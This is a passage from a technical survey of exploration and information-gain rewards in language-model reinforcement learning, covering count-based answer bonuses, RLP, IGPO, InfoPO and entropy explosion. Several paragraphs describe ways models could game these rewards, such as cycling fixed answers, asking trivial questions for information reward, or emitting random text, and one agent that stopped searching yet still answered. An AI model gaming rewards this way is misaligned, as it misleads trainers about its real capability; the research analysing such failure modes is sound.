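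A bonus for every new sequence of tokens would be impractical, because there are far too many possible sequences. Final answers are easier to count. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. Song and colleagues therefore reward an answer according to N, the number of times the model has given it to that problem:

bonus = min( 1, 1/√N )

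An answer seen four times gets a bonus of 0.5, and one seen 100 times gets 0.1. The method excludes the tokens of the final answer from the update, to prevent the model from just attaching odd answers to its reasoning.

The bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that the models kept returning to wrong answers. In a game with random outcomes, an agent may need to try an action many times to learn its value, but one rejection from a checker is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

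Song and colleagues got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers seen fewer than four times and negative for more common ones. This improved test scores for both models. They set the bonus to zero in groups where every answer is correct. The ordinary advantages in those groups are all zero, so the bonus would have been the only signal and would have discouraged the model from repeating correct answers.

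They also tried penalizing an answer for each repeat within the current batch. On unsolved problems, this raised the average number of different answers in a batch of eight from 4.81 to 5.39, while the count-based bonus raised it to 4.86. The penalty was better at preserving variety late in training, but the count-based bonus was better at finding new solutions during training. Either method could fail in principle, because a model could earn the bonus by filling a batch with its least-used answer, or avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every batch.

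Neither method is an obvious fix for majority voting. If all eight answers agree, each gets 1 from the vote and loses 7/8 of the penalty's weight. A single answer that differs from the rest gets zero, so differing scores higher than agreeing only if the weight exceeds 8/7, at which point the penalty outweighs the vote.

Other researchers have borrowed curiosity bonuses from game-playing agents. Song and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues that rewards novel reasoning using random network distillation, the method that did well in both Butterflies and Maze. Like other exploration bonuses, it is easier to justify when combined with a reward that can score a novel mistake as wrong.

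### Information about text and answers

Rewards for variety don't measure whether the model has learned anything. Some newer methods instead reward the model for reducing its uncertainty about something outside itself. These methods are the closest counterpart to epistemic value in language-model training.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a model for thoughts that help it predict existing text. The model reads part of a document and writes several short chains of reasoning before the next token. Each thought c earns

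r(c) = log p(next token given text and c) − log p̄(next token given text)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, which doesn't see the thought. Suppose a passage says that a train covered 150 kilometers in two hours and is about to state its speed. If the older version gives "75" a probability of 1/8, and the model gives it 1/2 after doing the division, the thought earns 2 bits. A thought that lowers the probability to 1/16 loses 1 bit.

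In RLP, the information is about the next token of a text that the model did not write. This avoids both the dark room and the noisy television. A thought can hardly improve the prediction of an obvious token, and it can't improve the prediction of a random one on average once the older version has learned the probabilities. The model also can't choose easier text. But RLP differs from epistemic value because a thought brings in no new observation and only helps the model use what it has already read.

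The older version needs to lag behind the model by the right amount. According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a frozen version would become too different from the model for a fair comparison, and one with no lag would shrink the reward toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies. RLP also subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the step that amplified tiny rewards in Wang's experiments.

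Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with RLP on a billion tokens of text, with a reward at only one randomly chosen position per document. For comparison, a second copy continued ordinary training on the same text. The scores are averages over math and science tests.

| Training | Before further training | After identical further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
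| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

About half of RLP's advantage over ordinary training remained after all three models had trained on worked solutions and known answers. A 12-billion-parameter model improved more, from 42.8 to 61.3, but unevenly. Its score rose from 54.1 to 78.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but fell from 70.6 to 57.2 on a set of competition problems. He et al. classify RLP as an external reward, and the results are consistent with their view that such rewards may avoid the limits of training on a model's own confidence.

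Information rewards are also useful for agents that search for evidence. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), rewards each step of a search for making the known answer more probable. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) gives the reward for step t as

r_t = log p(answer after step t) − log p(answer after step t − 1)

Suppose an agent has to find out where a film's director went to university. Finding the director's name raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.10, which earns 1 bit. Finding a biography then raises it to 0.80, which earns 3 bits. A search that finds nothing new earns zero. The last step instead earns a reward based on how closely the final answer matches the known one.

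IGPO rewards information about the task's correct answer. This makes it more useful than a general reward for reducing uncertainty, which would also reward the agent for learning irrelevant facts. But the trainer needs the answer to calculate the reward, whereas an active-inference agent estimates epistemic value from its own beliefs before it acts. If those beliefs are mistaken, the agent can expect to learn something and be misled instead. IGPO penalizes evidence that lowers the probability the agent assigns to the correct answer.

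The probabilities still come from a language model. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), IGPO takes them from the policy being trained, so the measure changes as the policy does. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by using a frozen reference model. *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model, and it improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exact-match score by 11.8 percent over PPO across seven question sets.

*TIPS* also relies on the reinforcement learning result that rewarding *changes* in a quantity doesn't alter which policy is best. Wang's prediction reward had the same form and still caused a collapse under GRPO's rescaling. IGPO also normalizes the rewards for its intermediate steps within each group, which could amplify small differences. But IGPO gives no reward for a predictable but useless search, an important difference from Wang's setup, which rewarded the agent for commands of that kind.

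*InfoPO* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with users, but measures information about the agent's own behavior. It compares the agent's next action with what it would have done without the user's reply, and rewards the message that prompted the reply. An agent could ask which of two harmless steps to take first and let the reply decide, earning 1 bit without getting closer to the user's goal. To keep the agent on task, *InfoPO* adds a reward for the outcome and gives more weight to information in groups where the outcome reward provides little guidance. Those are also the groups in which Wang's prediction reward did harm.

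Giving an information reward too much weight can reduce accuracy, even when the information concerns the task. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) compared several weights on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy was 29.9 percent without the reward, 34.6 percent at a weight of 0.6, 30.4 percent at 0.8 and 32.0 percent at 1.0. The uneven pattern suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

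A reward for the final answer doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps gathering evidence. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a search agent trained on that reward alone. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without a single search rose from 0.5 to 100 percent. Accuracy fell from 26.0 to 21.8 percent over the same period, and to 19.2 percent by step 500. In a later test, the agent never searched in 20,000 attempts, but it still wrote reports and gave a final answer in 99 percent of them. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that an agent can stop gathering outside evidence without any reward for low surprise. An information reward would give the agent a direct reason to search, but the experiment didn't include one.

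### When variety grows without better answers

Exploration bonuses can also raise a model's entropy too much. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards based on known answers and found that raising the upper clipping limit to 0.28 caused an "entropy explosion". Jin and colleagues had used the same limit without this problem, but they report that entropy rose faster with more updates per batch. A setting that prevents entropy from collapsing in one training procedure may therefore destabilize another.

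Du and colleagues then tried leaving out tokens in correct answers if the model already gave those tokens a probability of at least 0.99. As they expected, this stopped training from making the model even more certain of them. But entropy then rose continuously in all three models they tested, which they considered harmful to stability. When they left these tokens out only while entropy was below a target, entropy stayed near the target.

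Runaway entropy resembles the noisy-television problem, except that the model produces the noise itself. A language model can raise its entropy bonus just by writing less predictable text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would earn the largest bonus, about 17.2 bits per token, by choosing every token at random. It can't raise a reward like RLP's this way, because random thoughts don't help to predict a document.

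A target prevents entropy from rising without limit, but noise can meet it as well as useful variety can. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues studied produced random text, which could have met a target for token entropy.
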